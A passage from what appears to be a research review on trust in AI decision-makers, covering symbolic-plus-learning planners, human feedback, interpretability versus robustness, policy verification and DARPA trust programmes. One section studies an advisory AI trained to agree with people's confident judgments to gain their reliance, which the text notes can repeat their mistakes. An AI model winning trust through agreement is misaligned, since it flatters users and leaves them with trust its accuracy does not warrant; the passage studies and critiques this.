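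The researchers named six places and objects, such as the middle platform and the key, and defined 13 subtasks for moving between them. SDRL learned ten of these, and its final plan used seven. The character goes from the middle platform to the lower right ladder, the lower left ladder and the key, then back the same way and on to the right-hand door. This earned the full 400 points, a score SDRL reached after about 1.5 million samples of play. A rival called hDQN, which also learns subtasks but has no symbolic planner, did not reach it reliably after about 2.5 million.

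The values of −10 and −100 leave out the points for the key and the door, so they alone cannot explain why the planner chose a plan that earns both.

Three of the 13 subtasks were too difficult to learn, and two were learnable but unhelpful. Another, moving from the lower right ladder to the left of a rotating skull, reached a success rate of 90% and then quickly fell back to zero. Lyu and colleagues attribute the drop to instability in training the neural network. The planner scored subtasks only on recent attempts, so it dropped this one. A machine that keeps learning while it works with people would need the same continuous check, since it could lose a skill after being certified.

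A person can read the seven steps and see where the character is heading, but the moves within each step come from an unreadable neural network. Someone who reads "go to the lower right ladder" won't know when the character will jump or whether it will fall. The plan also depends on a separate program that recognises objects on the screen. If that program mistakes another object for the key, the plan will be wrong even though a person can read it.

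Neither paper tested whether people could predict the machine's behaviour from its plan. The 2018 paper calls interpretability a qualitative metric and presents the list of subtasks as evidence of interpretability. A table in the 2021 paper rates TDM "strong" and hDQN "weak" on how descriptive, persuasive and robust they are, but these are the researchers' own ratings. The robustness rating is based on how little TDM's learning curves varied between runs, which isn't evidence that TDM copes with changed conditions.

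The idea is still worth testing properly. In the Minecraft experiment, novices built faster when a status line showed the machine's current action, and a seven-step plan would also show them what comes next. But nobody compared the trust score with how much people trusted the plans, so there is no evidence that people would trust a high-scoring plan more, or that such a plan deserves more trust.

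### PACMAN and feedback from a person

Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Human-Centered Data-Driven Planner-Actor-Critic Architecture via Logic Programming*, added human feedback to the loop. The learner in PACMAN has two parts. The actor is the policy, which gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of each situation. After an action, the critic calculates how much better or worse things went than it expected:

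$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

A positive $\delta$ makes the actor more likely to choose that action again, and a negative $\delta$ makes it less likely. At each step of a plan, the planner can use only actions drawn at random from the actor's current policy, so it tends to build plans from actions that have worked well.

When a person gives feedback, it replaces $\delta$ in that update of the actor, while the critic continues to learn from the reward. Suppose the delivery robot predicts that a crossing will take 5 minutes and it takes 2. With $\gamma = 1$, $\delta$ is $-2 - (-5) = 3$, and the robot becomes more likely to cross. But if a dispatcher who saw a car brake gives feedback of −1, the robot becomes less likely to cross. If the dispatcher doesn't respond, the robot uses $\delta$ and keeps learning.

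Lyu and colleagues tested PACMAN on Taxi and on Four Rooms, a 10-by-10 grid with a dangerous area between the start and the goal. They tried four kinds of feedback: complete and correct, present only half the time, reversed 30% of the time, and both incomplete and reversed. PACMAN generally learned faster than two other methods that combine rewards with human feedback, and faster than a version of itself without the planner. Its results varied a lot at first, while the planner tried longer plans, but then settled.

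Random reversals are a fairly mild test. If 30% of the feedback has the wrong sign, the average signal still points in the right direction, with $0.7 - 0.3 = 40\%$ of its original strength, so a learner can recover by training longer. People's mistakes are rarely random. A dispatcher who can't see around a corner will give the same wrong advice there every time, and more training won't cancel out that error.

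Another set of tests came closer to this problem. In Four Rooms, the feedback encouraged the machine to enter the dangerous area, as a user who didn't know about the danger might. In Taxi, a confused passenger gave the wrong location, and the feedback encouraged the taxi to attempt a pick-up there. PACMAN learned well in both cases. In Taxi, it did so because the expert's rules allowed a pick-up only where the passenger was, so the planner never proposed one at the wrong location.

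The protection in Taxi therefore came from the rules overriding the person. This works when the rules are right and the person is wrong, but outdated rules would block good advice in the same way. The experiments did not test that case. The paper also reports no human participants, so it gives no evidence on how often people give feedback, how consistent they are or whether they find the task tolerable.

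PACMAN, the dissertation's framework for human feedback, doesn't really answer the question of how much autonomy a machine should have, although the dissertation presents it as an answer. The person rates an action after the machine has taken it, by which time the robot may already be stuck. Unlike a competence-aware system, PACMAN never asks for permission, hands over control or changes how much it does alone. TDM uses its success rates only to choose between plans, but they could also help decide how much a machine does alone. For example, a machine could ask a person to take over any subtask that succeeds less than 90% of the time.

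### Replacing the expert

All these systems need an expert to write the symbolic rules, and someone has to connect the symbols to what the machine senses. Lyu and colleagues argue that this is less work than it seems, because many tasks share ideas such as moving between places and picking things up. However, the 2023 survey *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* identifies the need for expert-provided planning models as a limitation of PEORL, SDRL and related work.

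Zhuo, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Creativity of AI*, removed part of that need with a system called SORL. It first acts at random until one of its symbols changes, for example when the character reaches a ladder. It records the situations before and after the change as a new rule, then practises making that change happen. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it wrote 11 such rules, including one that a character at the left ladder can pick up the key, if the key is still there, and earn 100 points.

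SORL reached 400 points after 0.7 million samples, while SDRL needed more than 1.5 million. SORL could reuse a skill under several rules, so it did not have to learn to walk to the door again once the character had the key. It discovered how the symbols change, but people still chose the symbols for the places and the key and supplied the program that recognised them on the screen.

Language models can now write the planning rules from ordinary text. *SPAR* (2025) points out that many earlier planners that used language models assumed a ready-made symbolic description. Instead of text, *UniDomain* (2025) uses recorded demonstrations of robots handling objects to learn a general set of planning rules without human correction.

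In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the rules for one action at a time. Automatic checks look for faulty syntax and inconsistent symbols, such as two names for the same property. Conventional planners then try to solve a sample problem with the complete set of rules. If every planner fails, several copies of the language model discuss the error messages and propose corrections.

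Across ten standard planning tasks, planners could solve 95% of test problems with rules written by DeepSeek-v4-flash and 93% with rules written by GPT-5-mini. All the failures were in the hardest task, Barman, where the success rates were 47% and 33%. When the models wrote the rules in a single attempt, the overall success rates were 53% and 71%. The method needs no list of symbols and no human corrections, but people still provide the action names, the object types and a description that someone has checked.

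A plan made with the generated rules may still fail in the world, because leaving a necessary condition out of a rule makes planning easier. For example, if the rules allow a taxi to pick up a passenger anywhere, the planner will find a very short plan that leaves the passenger behind. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the generated rules with the originals and found that they contained 98% to 99% of the necessary conditions and 97% of the effects. These figures are high, but a single missing condition can matter a great deal, since PACMAN resisted the confused passenger because of a single necessary condition.

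Some language models may no longer need a separate planner. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models newly created planning tasks and checked every solution with a validation tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, and the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini did worse when the researchers disguised all the meaningful names, but it remained competitive with the best planners.

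The disguised tasks also illustrate a problem with TDM's assumption about interpretability. A machine can still find and check a symbolic plan whose names are meaningless, but no dispatcher could read it. Much of a symbolic plan's readability therefore depends on its names, so rules written by a language model need names that people understand as well as correct logic.

### Asking people about their trust

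In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured human trust, which TDM's researchers did not do. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional symbolic planner and others from GPT-4o, an older language model. The symbolic planner's plans were always correct, and the researchers arranged for half of GPT-4o's plans to be wrong.

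People's average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.7 for the symbolic planner and 4.0 for the language model before they learned whether each plan was correct, and 6.3 and 3.9 afterwards. This gives some support to TDM's idea of basing a trust score on success. It doesn't show that people prefer symbolic planners as such, because the two planners differed so much in accuracy.

Explanations of the language model's plans did not significantly change people's trust. People who saw explanations judged the plans correctly 88% of the time, compared with 76% for people who did not. But those who saw explanations were shown on screen whether the plan was right, and why, before they decided, whereas the others had to decide first. The difference may therefore have little to do with the explanations.

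When people could ask the language model to revise part of a plan, their trust afterwards averaged 4.5 instead of 3.9, although the revised plans were still wrong half the time. The difference was not statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues warn that this option could lead to overtrust. Their study compared only planners that were always right with planners that were right half the time, so it provides little evidence about a threshold at 90%. A test of TDM's score would need plans with success rates on both sides of that threshold, to see whether people's trust drops as sharply as the score does.

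## How robustness, interpretability and autonomy support or undermine one another

Lyu's dissertation has separate frameworks for robustness, interpretability and adaptive autonomy, but in a working machine they affect one another. People often argue that nobody can justifiably rely on a machine they don't understand, that a human supervisor makes up for a machine that copes badly with change, and that readable policies perform worse than unreadable ones. If all three claims were true, trustworthiness would require readable policies, but these would be less robust.

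### Whether reliance requires understanding

The argument that trustworthiness needs interpretability has two premises:

1. Relying on a machine is justified only if the person knows when it will fail.
2. Only an understanding of how the machine decides can provide that knowledge.

The first premise is slightly too strong. If failures are rare and minor enough, a dispatcher can reasonably let the robot cross every time without knowing which crossings will go wrong. But when failures are serious, the dispatcher needs to know when to expect them.

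The second premise has wide support. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report on military human-machine teams, describes an apparent consensus that people must understand how AI systems work to calibrate their trust. The best objection is that a track record is enough to calibrate trust. If a robot has made 1,000 crossings without a failure, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%, whether or not anyone knows how it makes decisions.

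Konaev and colleagues cite two studies in which reliability affected people's trust more than explanations did. In one, people's trust in a simulated robotic mule fell when it made errors, and information about its reasoning did not reduce the drop. In the other, a capable robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust. Both studies measured how much people trusted the robot, not whether that trust was warranted, so they are weak evidence about what justifies reliance.

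A track record does not carry over to changed conditions. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. According to Konaev and colleagues, its software had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation but coped badly with people who behaved unexpectedly, for example by walking beside a bicycle. Understanding how a system works can help in conditions its track record doesn't cover. A dispatcher who knows that the robot infers ice from air temperature can foresee trouble on a mild day when a shaded kerb is still frozen, even if the robot has never encountered one.

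A system's track record can mislead even when conditions stay the same. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision tree for the cart-pole task that scored almost perfectly but failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a failure.

That tree was readable, but finding its failures still took massive sampling. When a policy has no such failures, a computer can sometimes prove it without anyone understanding how the policy decides. So the second premise is false as stated. A machine that will face new or dangerous conditions needs evidence beyond its past performance, and understanding how it decides is one source of that evidence.

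People also need to understand the policy itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation that matches a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who can't tell which 10% is wrong still doesn't know when the machine will fail.

### Whether oversight makes up for brittleness

A brittle machine works well in familiar conditions and badly in others. The case for oversight is that a person can notice when the machine is in trouble and take over, so the team copes with conditions the machine can't handle alone. This works when trouble develops slowly and visibly, as when a robot stops in front of a box and waits for someone to drive it around.

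One objection is that oversight depends on attention, which tends to fade when a machine rarely fails. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulated flight in which 25 pilots missed 55% of automation failures. All of them also shut down an engine after a false fire alarm, although the engine's other readings were normal.

Another objection is that oversight hides brittleness. In an invented example, a robot would fail at 10% of crossings without oversight, but a dispatcher prevents 80% of those failures, so only 2% of crossings go wrong. A manager who sees only the 2% figure may conclude that the robot is 98% reliable and give the dispatcher four more robots to watch. If the dispatcher then prevents only 20% of the first robot's failures, 8% of its crossings go wrong, although the robot itself has not changed.

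The level of autonomy also determines whether a supervisor has time to act. In April 2003 a US Patriot missile system in Iraq misclassified a US Navy aircraft as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, this order caused it to fire seconds later, killing the pilot. Investigators partly blamed the operators' uncritical trust in automation.

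Supporters of oversight can reply that the failures are hidden because of how the team counts them. If the team counts every necessary takeover as a failure of the robot, the 10% becomes visible, and designers can use the takeovers to see which conditions to work on. This answers the second objection but not the first, and someone still has to judge which takeovers were necessary. Oversight can make a team more robust to failures that a person is likely to notice in time, but it is a poor reason to deploy a machine whose failures are sudden or hard to see.

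### Whether readable policies perform worse

The third argument is that interpretability reduces robustness. On this view, a readable policy has to be simple, simple policies perform worse because they miss distinctions that complicated ones can make, and a machine that performs worse is less able to cope with change. Konaev and colleagues accept the middle step, writing that developers have to choose between optimising for performance and for explainability.

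Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin criticises a chart of the supposed trade-off published by DARPA, the US defence research agency, because its axes had no units and it was not based on data. In Rudin's own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance significantly.

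*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates a rule that Rudin proposed for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. The rule would bar anyone from using an uninterpretable model unless they proved that no interpretable one was similarly accurate.

Rudin's claim is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful measurements, and most of the examples are single predictions. There is also a proof for one sequential task. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, show that a maze with $k$ box-shaped obstacles in $d$ dimensions always has an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree, with a depth of

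$$O(\log k + 2^d)$$

In a flat maze, the number of tests the decision tree needs per decision grows only with the logarithm of the number of obstacles. The proof extends the edges of every obstacle into lines across the maze. Some shortest route always runs between points where these lines cross, so the tree only has to find which rectangle the machine is in and compare that rectangle's corners.

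With 100 obstacles there are about 200 lines in each direction, which can form about 40,000 rectangles. 16 tests are enough to find the right one, but with that many rectangles a person could hardly read the whole tree. Mansour and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has found readable policies for games such as Go and chess, though this doesn't prove that none exist.

Results on other sequential tasks are mixed. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied neural networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves. The table shows average scores for some of their tasks.

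| Task | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did about as well as the networks on the first two tasks but lost roughly half the score on the last two. The tree beat the network in Lunar Lander, but that network scored below the 200 points that usually count as solving the task. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves caused the large losses. This fits an older result, in which a tree from Bastani and colleagues lost only 4% on a running robot task but had 9,757 nodes.

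Nobody could take in a tree with 1,024 leaves, so the table probably understates how much performance is lost when a tree is small enough for people to understand. When Ringer and Tokic made the trees smaller, scores in most tasks fell sharply below a certain size. Six leaves were enough for cart-pole, an easy case.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40,000 simplified policies. It estimated readability from a policy's size and the time it took to choose an action, without asking people. In Lunar Lander, simplifying policies up to a point did not reduce the score, and a small neural network was the best compromise between readability and score. In Pong, only fairly simple policies solved the game, and the best compromise was a tree. In Seaquest, whose state consists of 180 numbers, none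 of the simplified policies succeeded.

So readable policies do not always perform worse, but with current methods they often do on complicated tasks. The final step of the argument, from performance to robustness, has less support because these comparisons tested policies in the environments they were trained for. They don't show whether a tree that scores lower than a network in normal conditions would lose more or less performance than the network when conditions change.

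### Proving that a readable policy is safe

Readability can also help robustness, because simple policies are easier to check. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the measurements in Pong could shift before a policy changed its action. The calculation took under 3 seconds per situation for their decision tree. For a neural network, it took 12 to 649 seconds in four situations and had not finished after an hour in the fifth.

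The losing case in simplified Pong came from a flaw introduced by copying the network into a tree. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The tree made this flaw possible to find and, because it was readable, to fix without a longer paddle. The fix added one test at the top that chose a safer action, and the repaired tree was then proved never to lose. The original network did not share this flaw, but it might have had others, and there was no way to find out.

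König and colleagues check a tree by following all possible starting positions at once. Their program does the following:

1. It represents the starting positions as a box, with one dimension for each measurement.
2. It cuts the box along the tree's tests, so that every piece has a single action.
3. It calculates where each piece goes next and draws a slightly larger box around the result.
4. It repeats this for up to 200 steps and checks whether any box leaves the safe region.

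Since the boxes are never too small, a verdict of "safe" is a proof. A verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm.

Six cart-pole policies had nearly perfect scores, but attempts to prove each one safe for 200 steps failed. For one policy, the proof reached only 27 steps. All six passed the ten-step check that Bastani and colleagues had used.

When a check fails, the method traces the unsafe boxes back to earlier positions and trains the policy from there. In cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, but no policy reached 200, mostly because the program ran out of memory. The average score also fell from 496 to 423. In a task where a car must rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 attempts with the method produced a policy that provably reaches the goal, and the average score rose. Ordinary extra training produced such a policy in 46 of 60 attempts,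 so much of the gain came from training and checking repeatedly.

These proofs need an exact description of how the world responds to each action, and they cover a limited number of steps. A proof that assumes a dry road does not apply to an icy one. Designers could include a range of road conditions, as a robust Markov decision process does, but they would still have to choose the range.

Properties of a policy can be proved even if people cannot read the policy. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews methods for doing this with neural networks. The most mature methods check a single decision, for instance whether any small sensor error could make a robot drive toward an obstacle. Even this check is NP-hard, and a policy that passes it at every step can still fail over a long run as errors add up.

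Approximate verification is much faster than exact verification. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions, while a probabilistic method found about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and policies with memory as open problems. Proof is therefore not yet a realistic substitute for understanding how software agents make decisions.

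### When one property is present and another is missing

How much a person should rely on a machine depends on which of the three properties it lacks and what the person needs from it. All but one of the cases below are invented.

| Case | Present | Missing | Reliance it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot with five readable rules gets stuck in rain | Interpretability | Robustness | Let it work alone on dry days and keep it in when rain is likely |
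| A robot delivers in all weathers, but nobody can predict its route | Robustness | Interpretability | Trust it with parcels, but don't send someone to meet it on the way |
| A cart-pole tree fails from 12 in 100 million starts | Readable rules, high average score | Proof of safety | Enough for a game, but not if one failure is a disaster or an opponent can choose the start |
| A policy is proved safe on a dry road | Proof | Evidence about other conditions | Full reliance on dry roads, none on ice |
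| A brittle robot has an attentive dispatcher | Oversight | Robustness of the machine | Rely on the pair, but don't let the robot work alone |
| An agent asks before every command but gives no useful information | Low autonomy | Interpretability | Little more than without the requests, since the user can't judge them |

The dispatcher can rely on the readable robot more than its average success rate suggests, because the dispatcher can avoid sending it out in rain. This works only if the dispatcher can tell in advance when it will rain. If rain often starts halfway through a trip, knowing the robot's rules is much less useful.

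A message with the unpredictable robot's next destination might be enough for a teammate to plan around the robot, even if its policy isn't readable. Similarly, a status line was enough to help novices in the Minecraft study.

### Agreeing with people and correcting them

The machine that people accept may also differ from the one that would help them most. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) study this conflict in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* for an AI that advises a person who makes the final decision. They use "alignment" to mean that the AI agrees with the person where the person is confident, and "complementarity" to mean that it is right where the person is unsure.

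In one model of AI-assisted decisions, people keep their own answer when they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident. If a person would be wrong in 40% of unsure cases, an AI that errs in 10% of those cases but agrees with the person on half of the confident ones reduces the error rate on unsure cases to 25%. An AI that errs in 20% of the unsure cases but agrees on 90% of the confident ones reduces it further, to 22%, even though its advice is less accurate, because the person follows it more often.

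Amin and colleagues prove a lower bound on what extra agreement costs:

$$T \ge \frac{\lambda}{2\alpha - 1} \cdot \frac{d_c}{d_a} \cdot (-\cos\phi)$$

$T$ is the increase in loss on unsure cases per unit of disagreement that a small adjustment removes on confident ones. The model's parameters are at distance $d_a$ from those of the best agreeing model and $d_c$ from those of the best correcting model. The person's accuracy when confident is $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ compares how sharply the two losses curve. The angle between the directions in which the two losses rise fastest is $\phi$, so $-\cos\phi$ is positive when agreeing and correcting conflict. As a model approaches the best agreeing one, $d_a$ shrinks towards zero, and if the conflict persists, $T$ grows without limit.

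Their remedy is to train one model to agree and another to correct, and to show the person the advice of whichever is more confident. They call this the Rational Routing Shortcut. If the models' confidence is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ and the agreeing model is the more confident one wherever the person is confident, then, under one further condition, team accuracy is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of a switch that knows when the person is confident. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the losses, an ideal switch beats the best single model by at least

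$$\frac{(2\alpha-1)\,\mu\,p(1-p)\,D^2}{2}$$

Here $p$ is the share of confident cases, $D$ is the distance between the two specialist models, and $\mu$ is a minimum curvature of the losses. The guaranteed gain is largest when confident and unsure cases are equally common and the two specialists differ greatly.

The main test used images of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time on their own.

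| Source of advice | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agreeing model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Correcting model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switch that knows the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Switch based on the models' confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The switch produced the best team, but the switch alone was more accurate than that team. Some of the gain may therefore come from combining two specialists into a better classifier rather than from gaining the person's trust. Amin and colleagues stopped training early, at about human accuracy, so that the person could still contribute. They calculated the team results using people simulated from a small pilot study and the same model of reliance that the method assumes. The results therefore don't show that real people would respond this way.

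The theorem's claim that one model is not enough is also limited to simpler models, such as logistic regression, which can't easily behave in two different ways. A single, sufficiently flexible model could in principle learn to give the same advice, because the switch based on the models' confidence uses only the image.

A model that earns trust through agreement will also tend to repeat a person's confident mistakes. This does no harm in the reliance model, where confident people ignore advice anyway, but a real person might have listened to a warning. Trust that comes from agreement rather than accuracy is also unwarranted under Jacovi and Miller's test.

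The other experiment simulated university admissions. None of the tasks in either experiment was sequential, because one decision had no effect on the next case. A delivery robot that took the dispatcher's preferred route to win trust would also have to deal with wherever that route led. If it switched between an agreeing policy and a correcting one halfway through a trip, the dispatcher might find it less predictable and trust it less.

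## Research programmes and rules that set these properties as targets

Some publicly funded research programmes aim to raise people's trust in machines, some aim to make that trust match the machine's ability, and some aim to do both. An AI that won trust by agreeing with people would meet the first aim but not the second. Other programmes measure progress by better team results, or by proofs of safety that involve no people.

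### Four DARPA programmes

Between them, four programmes at DARPA, the US defence research agency, covered explanation, self-assessment, safety and trust.

| Programme | Aim | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | People understand AI systems and trust them appropriately | People's preferences, trust and performance |
| Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) | Machines know what they can do and when | Accuracy of the machine's predictions about itself |
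| Assured Autonomy | Evidence of safety that stays current while the machine operates | Proofs and vehicle demonstrations |
| Air Combat Evolution (ACE) | Pilots trust AI to fly in combat | Flying performance, and pilots' gaze, workload and interventions |

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the goal of XAI as systems that users can understand and "appropriately trust". Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, summarises user studies with about 12,700 participants. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they helped more when the AI was wrong. The effort of reading them could make performance worse. People preferred systems that gave explanations. Letting people advise a self-driving car raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did, but neither result shows that the trust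 was appropriate.

In one XAI study, radiologists saw examples that explained how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This is a success for interpretability, but it helps patients only if the radiologists can also tell when the algorithm is wrong. Other XAI work improved the machine without involving a user. One method checked whether an image classifier was using the same kind of evidence as in training, which raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on images of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on images of aircraft.

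CAML had a more specific target, a machine's knowledge of its own competence. According to DARPA's *CAML*, this knowledge would help operators choose a machine for a task and decide how much autonomy to give it. Israelsen and colleagues report that DARPA asked teams how they would validate these self-assessments in machines that did not use them to improve their own performance. This separates accurate self-assessment from better performance, since a delivery robot that refuses every icy crossing will have a better record even if its estimates of the risk are poor.

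Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, describe one CAML team's results. Their network estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, using images that included rain, snow and darkness. A second system learned which conditions affected the network and predicted how well it would do. They used four measures:

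- **Coverage** is how many of the conditions that affect competence the system identified. It exceeded 95%.
- **Correctness** is how often the system predicted which strategy, or pattern of internal activity, the network would use. It was 90%, and 100% when the system predicted a range of likely strategies instead of a single one.
- **Fidelity** is how often performance fell within the predicted range. It was 80% when the system used a short summary of the conditions and 99% when it used all the detail.
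- **Reliability** is how often the network meets an operator's requirement, such as detecting 99% of obstacles in time on sunny days.

Correctness rose because the question was easier, not because the machine was better. The fidelity figures suggest that a summary short enough for an operator to read may lose much of the accuracy. These figures are hard to interpret because Planer and Sierchio used the Brier score, where lower is better, and do not explain how they converted it to a percentage. If fidelity is 1 minus the Brier score, a system that always predicted a 50% chance of success would score 75%, so 80% would be unimpressive. Planer and Sierchio give no result for reliability, which is probably what an operator cares about most.

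DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme treated human involvement mainly as a burden. *Assured Autonomy* explains that machines without dependable autonomy need so much attention from operators that they bring little benefit. The programme proposed continual assurance, in which engineers give provisional evidence of safety at the design stage, then monitor and update it while the machine operates.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the programme's first 18 months. One team's safety monitor detected an obstacle and steered a small, taxiing test aircraft around it. When something obscured the camera, the monitor stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. Another team calculated the circumstances in which an AI system would behave unexpectedly, then confirmed in simulation that these circumstances led to unsafe behaviour. DARPA gave no failure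 rates, and listed robustness to environmental change and better coverage of hazards as work for the next phase. The programme's main product was a set of public software tools.

### Measuring pilots' trust

ACE is the clearest case of a programme that aims both to increase trust and to calibrate it. DARPA (2019) announced it as a way to increase trust in autonomous combat technology. DARPA also promises methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" that trust (*ACE*). The pilot would direct the wider battle while the AI handled the manoeuvres. DARPA chose dogfighting (close-range air combat) because new fighter pilots also learn it early and must prove themselves at it.

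In August 2020, an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how AI programs flew a modified F-16 in December 2022 with a safety pilot on board. The flights differed in some ways from the simulations but revealed no major problems.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell et al., 2022) measured trust by studying nine pilots in live flights. The pilots managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous system that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots switched the system off, how they divided their gaze between it and the mission, and their mental workload. These measures can show that one pilot relied on the system more than another, but not whose level of reliance was appropriate.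 The researchers left distinguishing appropriate trust from overtrust and undertrust to future work.

That sorting requires knowing how well the machine performed. In later dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off, which is good evidence that nothing went badly wrong. However, Breaking Defense (2024) reports that officials declined to release the AI's win/loss ratio, citing national security, so the public can't judge how much trust its fighting ability deserved.

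*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by ACE, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and other tasks. Trust and task performance rose and workload fell. The experiment only simulated control by autonomous pilots, and the system aided the human pilot's attention, so the rise in trust presumably did not reflect a better autopilot. More trust could still be reasonable if pilots with the system are more likely to notice the autopilot's mistakes. Showing this would require counting the mistakes that pilots caught with and without it.

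### Agendas outside DARPA

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a project on trustworthy reinforcement learning that names explainability and risk-awareness as the two critical factors. The project aimed to develop three kinds of algorithm: a planner that combines symbolic rules with learned subtasks, as the Auburn systems do; a method that learns explainable policies using logic; and risk-sensitive methods that are easier to tune. It also aimed to produce a theory of trust, but the award abstract mentions no experiments with people. As described there, the project could produce better algorithms without testing whether people rely on them more sensibly.

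The National Academies committee gave priority to the relationship between people and machines. It recommended six lines of research on trust, including how a person's ability to redirect a machine affects trust and how distrust differs from a lack of trust. It also noted that explanations are not always necessary or possible. For example, people work in teams with animals without sharing a language or an understanding of the task.

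Konaev and colleagues found that the word "trust" appeared in the descriptions of only 18 of 789 autonomy projects (2.3%) and 11 of 287 AI projects (3.8%) in the US military's 2020 research budget. They acknowledge that this count misses relevant work, because other descriptions mention robustness, explainability and similar properties. They consider engineering these properties necessary for trust but not sufficient. A new crew member may not trust a machine that the existing crew has come to trust, and a machine that keeps learning after deployment may become unpredictable to people who used to understand it.

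The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which worked on ACE, defined its target in terms of delegation. Llorens, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Future Defining Innovations*, describe overtrust as giving a machine tasks it can't do reliably, and undertrust as withholding tasks when the machine is clearly better than the best alternative. They want operators to know in which conditions a machine will work. This is difficult because people think in terms such as "day" and "night", which may not match the statistical patterns the machine uses in its sensor readings. The laboratory's research included onboard safety monitors, better transfer from simulation to reality, and mathematical proof. Johns Hopkins University also founded an Institute for Assured Autonomy, which covers policy as well as technology.

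Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme began in 2020 and divided the subject among research groups on trust, responsibility, resilience, security, verifiability, functionality, and governance and regulation. This let lawyers and social scientists take part as well as engineers, but it left the programme without a single measure of success. Its director went on to lead Responsible AI UK, which began in 2023 and covers AI more broadly.

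### The newer programmes

ACE's successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, concentrates on performance. DARPA's *AIR* lists two technical areas: models that represent uncertainty and improve with data, and algorithms for combat beyond visual range. It does not list measuring pilots' trust. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights in which an AI controlled an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit and the pilot could take control by flipping a switch. The programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that many hard questions remained about the trustworthiness of combat AI.

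Another programme, DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, targets team results directly. Its researchers use generative AI to simulate human teammates, then measure how many tasks the team completes compared with a baseline and how well the AI adapts. Simulation allows far more trials than experiments with people, but it also introduces a new proxy, because a machine could learn to work well with simulated people and still struggle with real ones, just as some Hanabi programs struggled with unfamiliar partners.

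DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), launched in June 2026 with NSF and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness to attack. The accompanying report calls for explanations that let operators predict failures, and for those explanations to be tested on realistic missions. It warns that automatically written explanations may be fluent but unfaithful and so lead to overtrust. It also sets two goals for autonomy. Models should stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high and they are near the limits of their competence, and advance approval from a person or monitor might be required only for high-stakes actions.

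These targets are more demanding than those of the XAI programme because they involve an operator's predictions, which can be wrong, rather than stated preferences. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that the second round of AI Forge added a fourth area, assurance, which includes the challenge of justifying continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change.

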